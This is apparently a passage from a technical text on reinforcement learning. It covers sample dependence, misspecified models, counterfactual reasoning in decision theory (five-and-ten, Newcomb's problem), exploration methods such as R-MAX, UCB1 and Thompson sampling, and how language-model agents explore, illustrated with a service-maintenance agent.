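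| 20 restarts spread over | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 night | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 nights | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| 20 nights | 20 | 20 |

More restarts on the same night add very little information. With ρ at 0.1, even 1,000 of them are equivalent to fewer than ten independent restarts. As a rough guide, if the agent treats its 20 clean restarts as two independent ones, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 13.9 to 77.6 percent.

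This dependence usually shows up as failure rates that differ from night to night by more than chance would explain. But the maintenance agent has never seen a failure, so it can't detect the correlation from its own record. The designer has to estimate ρ from similar services or choose a cautious value. The best remedy is to spread the trials over many nights.

Observations can also become dependent because the agent groups different situations together. Starre and colleagues at Delft University of Technology give a small example that also applies to restarts.

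Suppose the agent can see that the service is slow but not whether its cache is sound or fragmented. A restart is quick 60 percent of the time with a sound cache and 40 percent with a fragmented one. A quick restart leaves the cache sound, and a slow one leaves it fragmented. If the cache starts out sound, the first restart has a 60 percent chance of being quick, and the second has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent chance. If the two were independent, both would be quick 31.2 percent of the time. Both are actually quick 36 percent of the time, because one quick restart makes another more likely. A designer can check for this dependence by comparing how often restarts are quick after a quick restart and after a slow one.

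Strehl and Littman showed that the ordinary bounds still hold when visits to a state depend on each other, as long as every visit draws the next state from the same distribution. Starre's doctoral thesis, *Lost in abstraction* (2025), explains why that argument fails for grouped states. The outcomes of grouped states are dependent and also come from different distributions, and the earlier proofs can handle only one of these problems at a time.

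The Delft solution compares each outcome with its probability given the true, hidden state at that moment. These differences are zero on average whatever happened before, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far their sum can stray from zero. This bound requires about four times as many observations as the bound for independent samples. With three possible next groups, a total error of 0.1 across their probabilities and δ at 5 percent, the agent needs 4,061 observations instead of 958. If the designer can restart a copy of the service from any chosen state, the samples are independent and the agent doesn't need the extra observations.

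Even with many observations, the estimate describes the mix of hidden states that the agent happened to encounter. Starre and colleagues prove a guarantee for R-MAX that includes an extra loss, which more data doesn't reduce. If states in the same group have equal rewards and their transition probabilities differ by at most one percentage point, the guarantee for ten steps and three groups allows an extra loss of 4.05, out of a total reward of at most 10. The extra loss allowed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

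### When no version of the model is right

That loss remains because the grouped model can't describe the service exactly. Any learner has this problem if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a restart takes 40 seconds with no load, 60 at half load and 120 at full load, rising with the square of the load, but the agent fits a straight line. With loads spread evenly, the best line predicts 27, 67 and 107 seconds. A million restarts would determine this line almost perfectly, but its predictions would still be 13 seconds too low at no load and at full load.

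The standard KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework assumes that the learner's best hypothesis has no error. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári drop this assumption. They show that an efficient learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

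*Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2025) discusses a related problem, in which agents predict rewards as a weighted sum of d features and even the best weights leave an error of up to ε. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find an action within about ε of the best grows exponentially with d. An agent that accepts an error about √d times as large can learn from far fewer samples. With 25 features and an ε of 2 percentage points, that larger error is roughly 10 points.

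The agent needs fewer samples if only a few features matter. With k relevant features, it needs on the order of (d/ε)ᵏ samples, which is still about 1.6 million for two relevant features out of 25. Du and colleagues also prove that some of the extra error is unavoidable. Even with a single feature, an agent may have to try at least 90 percent of all the actions to be 95 percent confident that every action's estimate is off by less than 2ε, in which case it gains almost nothing from having a model.

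A designer can detect a wrong model from the pattern of its errors on restarts kept out of training. The straight line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and more data doesn't shrink these errors. A more flexible model can remove them, but it needs more observations. A designer who keeps the line has to add its error to the statistical margin. If users can tolerate an error of at most 10 seconds, the agent shouldn't act on the line's estimate at full load, however many restarts it has recorded.

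## Estimates for actions the agent never takes

When the maintenance agent's model of restarts is wrong, its restarts produce errors that a designer can look for. An action it never takes produces no such errors, so a false belief about that action can last, as it did for the first learner in the navigation problem.

In that problem, one trip was enough to correct the estimate. Decision theorists study a harder case, in which the agent also knows how it will behave. An agent that is certain it won't take an action still needs an estimate of what would happen if it did. This estimate is a counterfactual expectation, and it isn't obvious what would make it correct.

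### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, describes an agent choosing between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. The agent cares only about money, so it should take the 10. But it knows its own program, and it decides by searching for proofs. It takes the 5 if it finds a proof that doing so brings more money than taking the 10, and otherwise it takes the 10.

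Now consider a sentence, S: "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing." S looks false, but the agent can prove it:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and this agent doesn't take the 10.
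4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can work through this reasoning and prove that it holds.
5. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and S is true. But S is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, so the agent is wrong to treat S as information about what the 10 is worth. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no error to find.

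Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the 10 in this simple world, where the correct proof is very short. In a world that is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays almost as short, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related difficulty. It might value taking the 10 at the reward it expects given that it takes the 10. Calculating this conditional expectation means dividing by the probability of taking the 10. If the agent is certain to take the 5, that probability is zero and the expectation is undefined.

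Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either, as Garrabrant (2017) shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor sets probabilities through a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on statements. Suppose a rich trader bets heavily that taking the 10 would earn the agent less than taking the 5, and the bets are cancelled if the agent doesn't take the 10. The bets lower the market's estimate of what the 10 would earn, so the agent takes the 5. The trader then gets its money back and can make the same bets in the next round.

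### Forced exploration

The usual fix is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent ignores its estimates with a small probability ε and takes a random action. Agents also explore to raise their long-run reward, but here the purpose is to ensure that the conditional expectation exists and that the agent has data to estimate it.

Suppose the agent takes the 10 in 1 percent of rounds, whatever it believes. After 1,000 rounds it has taken the 10 about ten times and received 10 dollars each time. Its conditional expectation for taking the 10 is now 10 dollars, so it switches to the 10. From then on, the same rule makes it take the 5 in 1 percent of rounds, which lowers its average reward to 9.95 dollars.

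An agent that is slightly unsure of its own behavior can still misjudge actions it almost never takes. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left of two paths and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the agent loses 10 points by taking the right path and another 1,000 from the damage. Conditional on going right, it then expects to lose 1,010 points, nearly all of them from the damage. If the agent instead goes right at random once in 100 trips, while cosmic rays strike once in a billion, nearly all its trips to the right involve no damage and the expected loss is close to 10.

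But forced exploration can be dangerous. Garrabrant warns that even a small chance of a bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If a maintenance agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a database, it will delete one about every 1,000 days.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant considers an agent that almost never explores in reality. Instead, it simulates worlds in which its random draw came out differently and learns from what happens there. This works only if the agent can simulate the world well and nothing in the real environment responds to what it does in the simulations.

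### When acting at random differs from choosing

Forced exploration works only if the agent can't tell in advance whether it is about to explore. Suppose the maintenance agent sees the random draw before it makes its estimate. It can then treat forced and chosen noon restarts as two separate state-action pairs, and the forced trials count only towards the first. When the agent knows that it isn't exploring, the probability of a noon restart is zero again, so it has no evidence about what a chosen restart would do.

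One way to prevent this is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. The agent then can't be certain of its choice without being wrong. But this only makes exploration unpredictable to the agent. An action may still have different results when taken unpredictably than when taken regularly.

*Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's program, and wants someone who wouldn't steal. An applicant whose policy was to steal wouldn't get the job, but a single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. If the applicant learns only from random thefts, it will overestimate the value of stealing.

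Garrabrant adds a predictor to the five-and-ten problem to show how much an agent can lose in this way. The predictor has only as much information as the agent and can't predict individual random trials. Suppose the agent explores in 1 percent of rounds and receives the bill it takes plus 100 dollars times the predicted probability that it takes the 5.

If the agent usually takes the 5, the bonus is 99 dollars, so it gets 104 dollars for taking the 5 and 109 when it explores and takes the 10. If it usually takes the 10, the bonus is 1 dollar, so it gets 11 dollars for the 10 and 6 for the 5. Either way, it gets 5 dollars more when it takes the 10. So it learns to take the 10 and earns about 11 dollars a round, though it would have earned 104 if it usually took the 5.

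The agent's records accurately show what happens when it departs from its habit once, but not what would happen if it had a different habit, because the prediction would change along with the habit.

This can happen without an ideal predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which an autonomous car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which days are which, so they treat the car the same way on both. The trial might favor careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they avoid risks, drivers may cut them off, which makes trips longer and removes some of the safety benefit. Similarly, a few random restarts might show that restarting a service is an easy fix for its memory problems. If engineers learn that the agent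 always restarts the service, they may stop fixing the memory leaks.

### What learners settle on when the environment responds to their policy

Bell and colleagues study this problem in general. They extend the Markov decision process so that rewards and next states can depend on both the action the agent takes and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. They then examine what happens to value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each state-action pair and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

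If a learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles down, it can provably settle only on a policy whose actions all have the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable. The estimates usually become accurate only if the learner keeps trying every action. If some other action were better under the policy, these trials would eventually reveal it, and the learner would change its behavior.

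A ratifiable policy can still be a poor one. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take just a closed box or both the closed box and an open one. The open box always contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one.

In Bell and colleagues' version, the small prize is 5, the large one is 10, and the chance that the closed box is full equals the agent's probability of taking only that box. At any probability, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The only ratifiable policy is therefore always to take both, which earns 5 per round, although an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

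Other problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that follows the same policy. Each receives 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. If the agent has settled on *b*, it gets nothing when it occasionally tries *a*, because the opponent is still choosing *b*. The agent can therefore keep earning 1, although a policy of always choosing *a* would earn 2.

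Sometimes a learner cannot settle. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle from 1976, Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and the agent must avoid being in the same city. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. Escaping is worth 10, and meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0. In Bell and colleagues' asymmetric version, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5.

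If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *q*, going to Damascus brings 10*q* on average, and going to Aleppo brings 5*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 5*q*.

| Chance of going to Aleppo | Average reward in Damascus | Average reward in Aleppo | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 9.5 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 66.7% | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 90% | 9 | 5.5 | 5.85 |
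| 100% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The two cities are equally good only when 10*q* = 10 − 5*q*, which gives *q* = 2/3. This is the only ratifiable policy, and here it is also the best one.

Suppose a learner takes the action with the higher estimate 90 percent of the time and the other action 10 percent of the time. When it favors Aleppo, Aleppo brings 5.5 on average and Damascus brings 9, so its estimates eventually favor Damascus. Once it favors Damascus, Damascus brings 1 and Aleppo brings 9.5, so it eventually switches back. The learner keeps switching forever and never settles on going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, because its rule only lets it go there 10 or 90 percent of the time. More data doesn't help, since each switch makes the old data misleading. A security program that inspects one of two servers each night has a similar problem if an intruder knows its habits.

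A softmax learner can mix actions in any proportion. It chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimate, and over time it favors actions with higher estimates more strongly. In Bell and colleagues' simulations, it reliably reached the two-thirds mix if this change was slow enough. But they also construct a problem with three actions and prove that the learner's policy almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose all three actions equally often, but the rewards push the learner away from an even mix whenever it gets close.

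If the learner stops trying some actions, it can settle as long as the actions it still takes are equally good, so it can get stuck on any single action. It can keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which is the best policy there, but it can also keep taking the 5 in the five-and-ten problem. A learner that never stops exploring can't settle on either of these choices.

### Should the two kinds of expectation agree?

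Decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem because counterfactual and conditional expectations favor different choices in it. Causal decision theory uses counterfactual expectations and recommends taking both boxes, which is always worth 5 more because the agent's choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory uses conditional expectations and recommends taking only the closed box, because agents that do so usually find the large prize.

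In his post *Dutch-Booking CDT* (revised 2020), Demski argues that a rational agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. Otherwise a bookmaker can sell the agent a bet and buy it back at a lower price, so the agent loses money whatever happens.

Suppose the maintenance agent thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it will restart the service at noon. Its counterfactual estimate is that a restart would save 20 minutes, but its conditional estimate, given that it does restart, is 12 minutes. The bookmaker sells a contract that applies only if the agent restarts. The contract pays the holder one cent for every minute the saving falls short of 20, and costs the holder one cent for every minute above 20.

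Before the decision, the agent uses its conditional estimate to value the contract at 0.25 × 8 = 2 cents, so it pays 1 cent for it. When deciding, it uses its counterfactual estimate of 20 minutes. By that estimate, the contract is worth nothing if the agent restarts, and it is certainly worth nothing if the agent doesn't. The agent therefore accepts a tenth of a cent to give the contract back, losing 0.9 cents overall. These amounts are too small to affect whether it restarts.

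Demski's argument doesn't justify trusting averages from a log of other people's restarts, because it is about the agent's own choices, given everything the agent knows just before deciding.

The agent's possible loss is proportional to the probability of the action. If the chance of a noon restart were one in 10,000, the contract would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent. If the chance were zero, the agent could lose nothing, so the argument doesn't help with actions that the agent is certain not to take. Demski is also unsure how much weight arguments from guaranteed losses deserve.

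Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) reach a similar result with a different argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which causal decision theory recommends a purchase that loses money on average, and extend the example to a sequence of choices. Some philosophers reject the premise that an agent's choice can be evidence about the past. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses their view that an agent should treat its choice as independent of past events while it is still deliberating. On that view, the two kinds of expectation wouldn't differ in Newcomb's problem.

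### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, try to avoid using counterfactual expectations. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives a reward. The theory never assigns a value to the options the agent didn't take.

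The theory judges the agent against a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a claimed reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis claims more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the claims by a total that grows without limit.

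In the five-and-ten problem, let 10 dollars count as 1 and 5 dollars as 0.5. An agent that always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5 meets the first requirement. However, one hypothesis recommends the 10 and predicts a reward of 1. Because 1 is more than the agent's estimate of 0.5, the agent has to test this hypothesis, and every test yields exactly 1. The shortfall stays at zero, so the agent may not keep rejecting the hypothesis, and after some point its estimate has to be 1. By the first requirement, its average reward must then also be 1, so it has to take the 10 in nearly every round.

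Believing that the 10 would bring nothing doesn't justify passing it up here. The agent is justified in rejecting the more favorable claim only if that claim has failed tests, and the agent can't test it without taking the 10.

By the same reasoning, if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, its long-run average reward will be at least that high. It also learns to value unpredictable options at their average reward. Suppose one option pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi, 0 or 1, and another pays 0.6. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. The theory described here instead requires an agent that can't predict such digits better than chance to learn to take the 0.6.

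The theory also handles problems in which the agent's choice undermines its own prediction. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would want to choose the opposite of whatever it was going to choose. Under the theory, the agent learns to take the first option, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

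A common alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lower the agent's reward. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first option gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second option gives *p*/4 more. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25. Always taking the second has no regret but earns only 0.25, so an agent that minimizes regret chooses the lower reward.

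They also conclude that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, while Bell and colleagues' learners take both. The results are compatible because the predictors can differ. If the predictor foresees each choice, including the tests, taking one box brings the large prize every time, and the general result about guaranteed rewards applies. If the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, an agent that takes one box only in rare random tests will usually find the closed box empty. It can then reject the hypothesis and take both boxes without violating either requirement. So even under this theory, testing an action can give a different result from adopting it as a policy.

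When two such agents play a game, the theory implies that each earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. Above that level, the theory allows almost any pattern of play, including cooperation in games where standard learning methods lead both players to defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet the requirements by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids its claimed reward or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The winner determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and receives the reward that follows. A hypothesis that claims too much loses wealth and can no longer win. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it is eventually tested again.

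This can be extremely slow. In the paper's example, the hypothesis in place *i* on the list receives 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*. Suppose the hypothesis in first place recommends the 5 and always bids 0.5. If the hypothesis that recommends the 10 is in second place, it can outbid the first after four rounds. In fourth place, this takes 1,674 rounds, and in fifth place about 150,000. The theory guarantees good behavior only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward of the current decision.

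The tests also carry the same danger as forced exploration. If a hypothesis keeps recommending deleting a database and predicts the maximum reward for it, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis as long as the agent's own estimate is lower. The tests may become rarer over time, but under the theory they can't stop.

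## Trying an action in order to learn about it

Exploration means taking an action partly to learn what it does, while exploitation means taking the action with the best current estimate. When an agent tries an action it is unsure about, it may earn less reward now, but what it learns can improve every later choice. The agent's designer therefore has to decide which promising actions are worth testing.

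### What a trial costs and what it can earn

Suppose a restart always takes 40 seconds. The maintenance agent could also try a new repair, which it thinks is equally likely to take either 20 seconds every time or 80 seconds every time. Trying the repair once would take 50 seconds on average, 10 more than a restart. If the repair takes 20 seconds, the agent saves 20 seconds at every later incident, and if it takes 80, the agent goes back to restarting. The trial therefore saves an average of 10 seconds at each later incident.

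If this is the last incident before the company retires the service, the agent should restart. With one more incident to come, the trial breaks even, and with 100 more it gains 990 seconds on average. Discounting later incidents has a similar effect to limiting their number. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later incidents together count for nine times as much as the present one, so the trial is worth 90 − 10 = 80 seconds.

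The calculation changes if the agent can practice first. Suppose it gets 30 trials on a copy of the service and must then choose one repair permanently. A failed trial on the copy harms nobody, so the agent should use its trials where the results could change its final choice. The Gittins index, which scores each action from its own record and the discount factor, is an exact method for maximizing discounted total reward. But *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (2026) points out that this index is not optimal for a fixed number of trials followed by a single choice.

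The Gittins index also applies only to bandit problems, in which the agent faces the same set of actions each time and its choices don't change the situation. When actions do lead to new states, the ideal amount of exploration is usually too hard to compute. Practical algorithms use simpler rules, and many of them rely on optimism, which means treating an uncertain action as if it were as good as the data allow.

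### R-MAX step by step

R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies optimism to Markov decision processes. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, describe a version for rewards between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The designer chooses a sample threshold, m, and the agent proceeds as follows:

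1. It counts how often it has tried each state-action pair and records the rewards and next states.
2. It assigns the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), to every pair that it has tried fewer than m times.
3. It calculates the policy that would earn the most if these values were correct.
4. It takes the action that this policy recommends.
5. When a pair reaches m trials, it replaces the assumed value with estimates from those m trials and plans again.

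Suppose the maintenance agent has only one state and two actions, and γ is 0.9. It has restarted the service m times with an average reward of 0.6, so restarting forever is worth 6. It has rolled back to the previous software version fewer than m times, so R-MAX values that action at 10. The agent therefore keeps rolling back until it has done so m times. If the average reward is then 0.8, rolling back is worth 8 and the agent continues to do it. If the average is 0.4, rolling back once and then restarting forever is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8, so the agent returns to restarting.

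When there are several states, the agent also takes extra steps to reach unfamiliar state-action pairs. If a pair is two steps away, its assumed value of 10 is discounted to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, which is still more than 6.

### Why the agent either does well or learns

R-MAX overestimates the value of unfamiliar state-action pairs, so its estimate of its plan's value is at least about as high as the best value available. If the agent then meets only familiar pairs, its estimates are accurate, so it earns roughly the estimated value and does nearly as well as possible. It can fall well short only if it is likely to meet an unfamiliar pair. Each time it meets one, it gains an observation of that pair, and this can happen at most m times before the pair becomes familiar.

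Strehl and colleagues turn this into a proof by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, about 60 when γ is 0.95 and the tolerance ε is 1. If the chance of meeting an unfamiliar pair within those steps is below 2.5 percent, the agent's policy is within 4ε of the best. Otherwise, the agent has at least a 2.5 percent chance of meeting an unfamiliar pair and learning from it. With S states and A actions, it can make at most S × A × m such observations, so the number of steps on which it does badly is also limited.

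The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one on only a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this number grows as

S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

Doubling the number of states multiplies the limit by four, and halving ε multiplies it by eight. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies it by 64. For ten states, three actions, an ε of 1 and a γ of 0.95, the expression comes to about 19 billion. An agent making one decision per minute would take more than 36,000 years to make that many.

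This is a worst-case limit. Strehl and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, the number of steps any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as SA/ε² times ln(S/δ). In the same example, with δ at 5 percent, this is only about 160 steps, again without constants. The gap between the two figures is large, so better algorithms and better proofs may be possible.

Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, closed part of the gap by letting the agent keep learning about a pair after m trials, when R-MAX would stop. Their algorithm, Mormax, can collect another m observations and estimate the pair again, but it accepts the new estimate only if it doesn't raise the pair's value. Each batch can then be smaller, and the limit grows almost in proportion to the number of states instead of its square. In the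 example, the main expression falls from 19 billion to 1.9 billion.

The guarantee doesn't limit when the bad steps happen or how bad they are. A maintenance agent might do well for years, then meet a rare kind of incident and try an unfamiliar action on a payment system at its busiest hour. Under the guarantee, that step counts the same as a slow restart of an internal dashboard at night.

### Why R-MAX often does poorly in practice

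R-MAX ignores everything it has observed about a state-action pair until it has tried that pair m times. *V-MAX* (Rao and Whiteson, 2012) gives an example with two actions, one that always earns nothing and one that always earns the maximum. If m is 1,000 and the agent has tried each action 500 times, R-MAX still rates them equally and chooses between them at random.

V-MAX, their alternative, assumes only that the remaining trials will go perfectly. After n trials, a pair's value is

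(n/m) × (estimate from the data) + (1 − n/m) × (highest possible value).

In the example, one trial of the worthless action lowers its value below that of the other action, which stays at the maximum, so the agent never needs to try the worthless one again. If the better action earned 0.9 instead of 1 and the agent cared only about immediate reward, it would still try the worthless action about 100 times, a tenth of the number R-MAX might need. Rao and Whiteson prove the same limit on bad steps for V-MAX as for R-MAX, and report that V-MAX did substantially better in two test problems.

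Another option is to add to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as the number of trials, n, grows. One version of model-based interval estimation, the method that Strehl and Littman analyzed in 2008, adds β/√n, where the designer chooses β. The incentive to try an action therefore declines gradually instead of ending at a threshold.

Even these methods can explore for far too long if the designer uses the settings the theory requires. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) notes that earlier papers rarely tested such algorithms, or tested them only after changing the settings so much that the guarantees no longer applied. Kawaguchi's method adds h imaginary observations, all with the best possible result, to the record for each state-action pair. If h is 8, these make up 29 percent of the record after 20 real trials and 4 percent after 200.

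On a standard test problem with five states in a chain, where an agent that explores too little stays near the start, Kawaguchi's method earned more reward per step than the alternatives. Two of the alternatives did reasonably well, but only with settings that made their guarantees meaningless. Kawaguchi's method has a weaker guarantee, because for a small h the agent may settle for the best policy it could find with h more observations of each pair, which may not be the best policy overall.

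### Two rules for choosing among a few actions

A maintenance agent that chooses among a few repairs for the same kind of incident can treat the choice as a bandit problem. Suppose repair A has succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and repair B in 2 of 3. UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, gives each action the score

average + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of trials of that action and t is the total number of trials, here 23. The agent takes the action with the highest score. A pessimistic agent could subtract the same margin instead of adding it.

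| Repair | Success rate | Margin | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| B, 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1.45 | 2.11 | −0.78 |

The optimist tries B, while the pessimist keeps A. The scores can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of possible success rates, but only their order matters here. The margins are wide because the formula corresponds to a Hoeffding bound with δ equal to 1/t⁴, or about 1 in 280,000 after 23 trials.

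If B now fails three times in a row, its score drops to 1.38 and UCB1 returns to A. But the logarithm keeps growing, so B's score slowly rises again while the agent isn't using it. If A continues to succeed 90 percent of the time, UCB1 tries B again after about seven more uses of A. These trials become rarer over time, and the total reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best action grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

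The pessimist stays with A as long as A keeps working, even if B is the better repair. A repair that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of failing at least once in its first three trials.

Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, explores at random but favors promising actions. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each action's success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. With uniform priors, the agent has about an 11 percent chance of trying B next instead of A. That chance falls to about 0.4 percent if B fails three more times, and rises to about 25 percent if B succeeds three more times instead.

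With the same priors, A's expected success rate is 86 percent and B's is 60 percent, so each trial of B means about a quarter of a successful repair lost on average. That loss is reasonable if the agent expects hundreds of similar incidents, but not if it expects three. Neither UCB1 nor Thompson sampling in this form uses the number of remaining decisions, so a designer who knows the service will soon close should turn exploration off early.

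### Actions that the agent can't undo

Optimism carries the same danger as forced exploration, because a single trial can do permanent damage. Bandit problems exclude this possibility, because the agent has the same actions available after every trial. Some guarantees for problems with many states also exclude it by assumption. Kawaguchi lists three common assumptions: that states remain reachable, that the agent can reset everything, or that it can sample any state-action pair at any time. None of these holds after an agent deletes a live database and its backups.

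The guarantee for R-MAX doesn't need these assumptions, but it barely accounts for the damage exploration can do. Suppose a working service earns 0.9 per step, so it is worth 18 at γ = 0.95, and deleting its database stops it from ever earning again. The agent has never tried deletion, so R-MAX assigns deletion a value of 20 and the agent deletes the database.

The guarantee compares the agent's policy with the best policy available from the agent's current state. The deletion counts as one bad step. Afterwards, every policy earns zero, so the agent's policy is as good as the best one. An agent that destroys the service on its first day can therefore meet the guarantee.

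R-MAX offers a partial remedy, but only for dangers the designer knows about. Strehl and colleagues let the designer replace the highest possible value with a lower ceiling for any state-action pair, as long as the pair's true value isn't above the ceiling. With a ceiling of zero on deletion, the agent almost certainly won't try it while a better action is available. For an unfamiliar action that might be irreversible, the agent should use a copy of the service or run a check that doesn't require taking the action.

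### Exploring within a budget

When failures are harmful but recoverable, the agent can limit how much it loses by exploring. Wu, Shariff and colleagues introduced conservative bandits in 2016 for companies that already have an acceptable way of acting, called the baseline. At every point, the agent's total expected reward must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned by then. An algorithm can meet this condition with high probability by choosing an action optimistically, as UCB1 does, and then checking whether the condition would still hold if the action turned out badly. If it wouldn't, the agent uses the baseline.

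Suppose the baseline repair succeeds 90 percent of the time and α is 10 percent, so the agent must average at least 0.81 successes per incident. If it assumes that every trial of an unfamiliar repair will fail, it must use the baseline nine times for each trial. With α at 1 percent, it must use the baseline 99 times. As the new repair builds up a good record, the agent can assume a higher worst-case success rate and test it more often. With α at 10 percent, it needs only two or three baseline uses per trial once the lower limit on the new repair's success rate reaches 60 percent, and none once that limit is above 81 percent.

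This method therefore spreads exploration over time, letting the agent experiment only after it has built up enough good results. But it limits only the total loss, so it makes sense only if good results can make up for bad ones. If a failed repair does as much harm as 1,000 successful repairs do good, and α is 10 percent, the agent needs about 11,000 uses of the baseline before the method allows one trial. If no number of successful restarts could make up for the failure, the agent shouldn't use this method to explore the action.

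### Do language-model agents explore too little?

A language-model agent usually has no explicit rule for exploration. It reads a record of what it has tried and chooses the next action in words. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such agents often settle on one action too early, though this doesn't always lower their performance much.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three models on repeated choices between two planets with hidden chances of finding gold. Each model played 200 runs of 100 choices in every condition. At the least random setting, when both planets had a 25 percent chance of gold, each model chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time in 90 to 97 percent of runs. This didn't reduce the gold they could expect to find, because the planets were equally good. When one planet had a 75 percent chance and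 the other 25 percent, GPT-4.1 found gold an average of 73 times per run at the same setting and Gemini-2.5 found it 74 times, close to the ideal of 75.

Settling early does more harm when the better option is harder to recognize. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents to give a task to in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, they usually committed to one within the first few rounds, even though it was often the worse one. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule on the same problem mostly chose the better agent and occasionally tried the other.

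In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a decent solution is easy to find and a much better one is hidden. In one task, the agent searches a tree where some branches start well but improve little, while others start badly but lead to high rewards. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 percent of the best possible reward, compared with 94 percent for a simple random rule that favors promising branches. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77 percent and the simple rule reached 97 percent.

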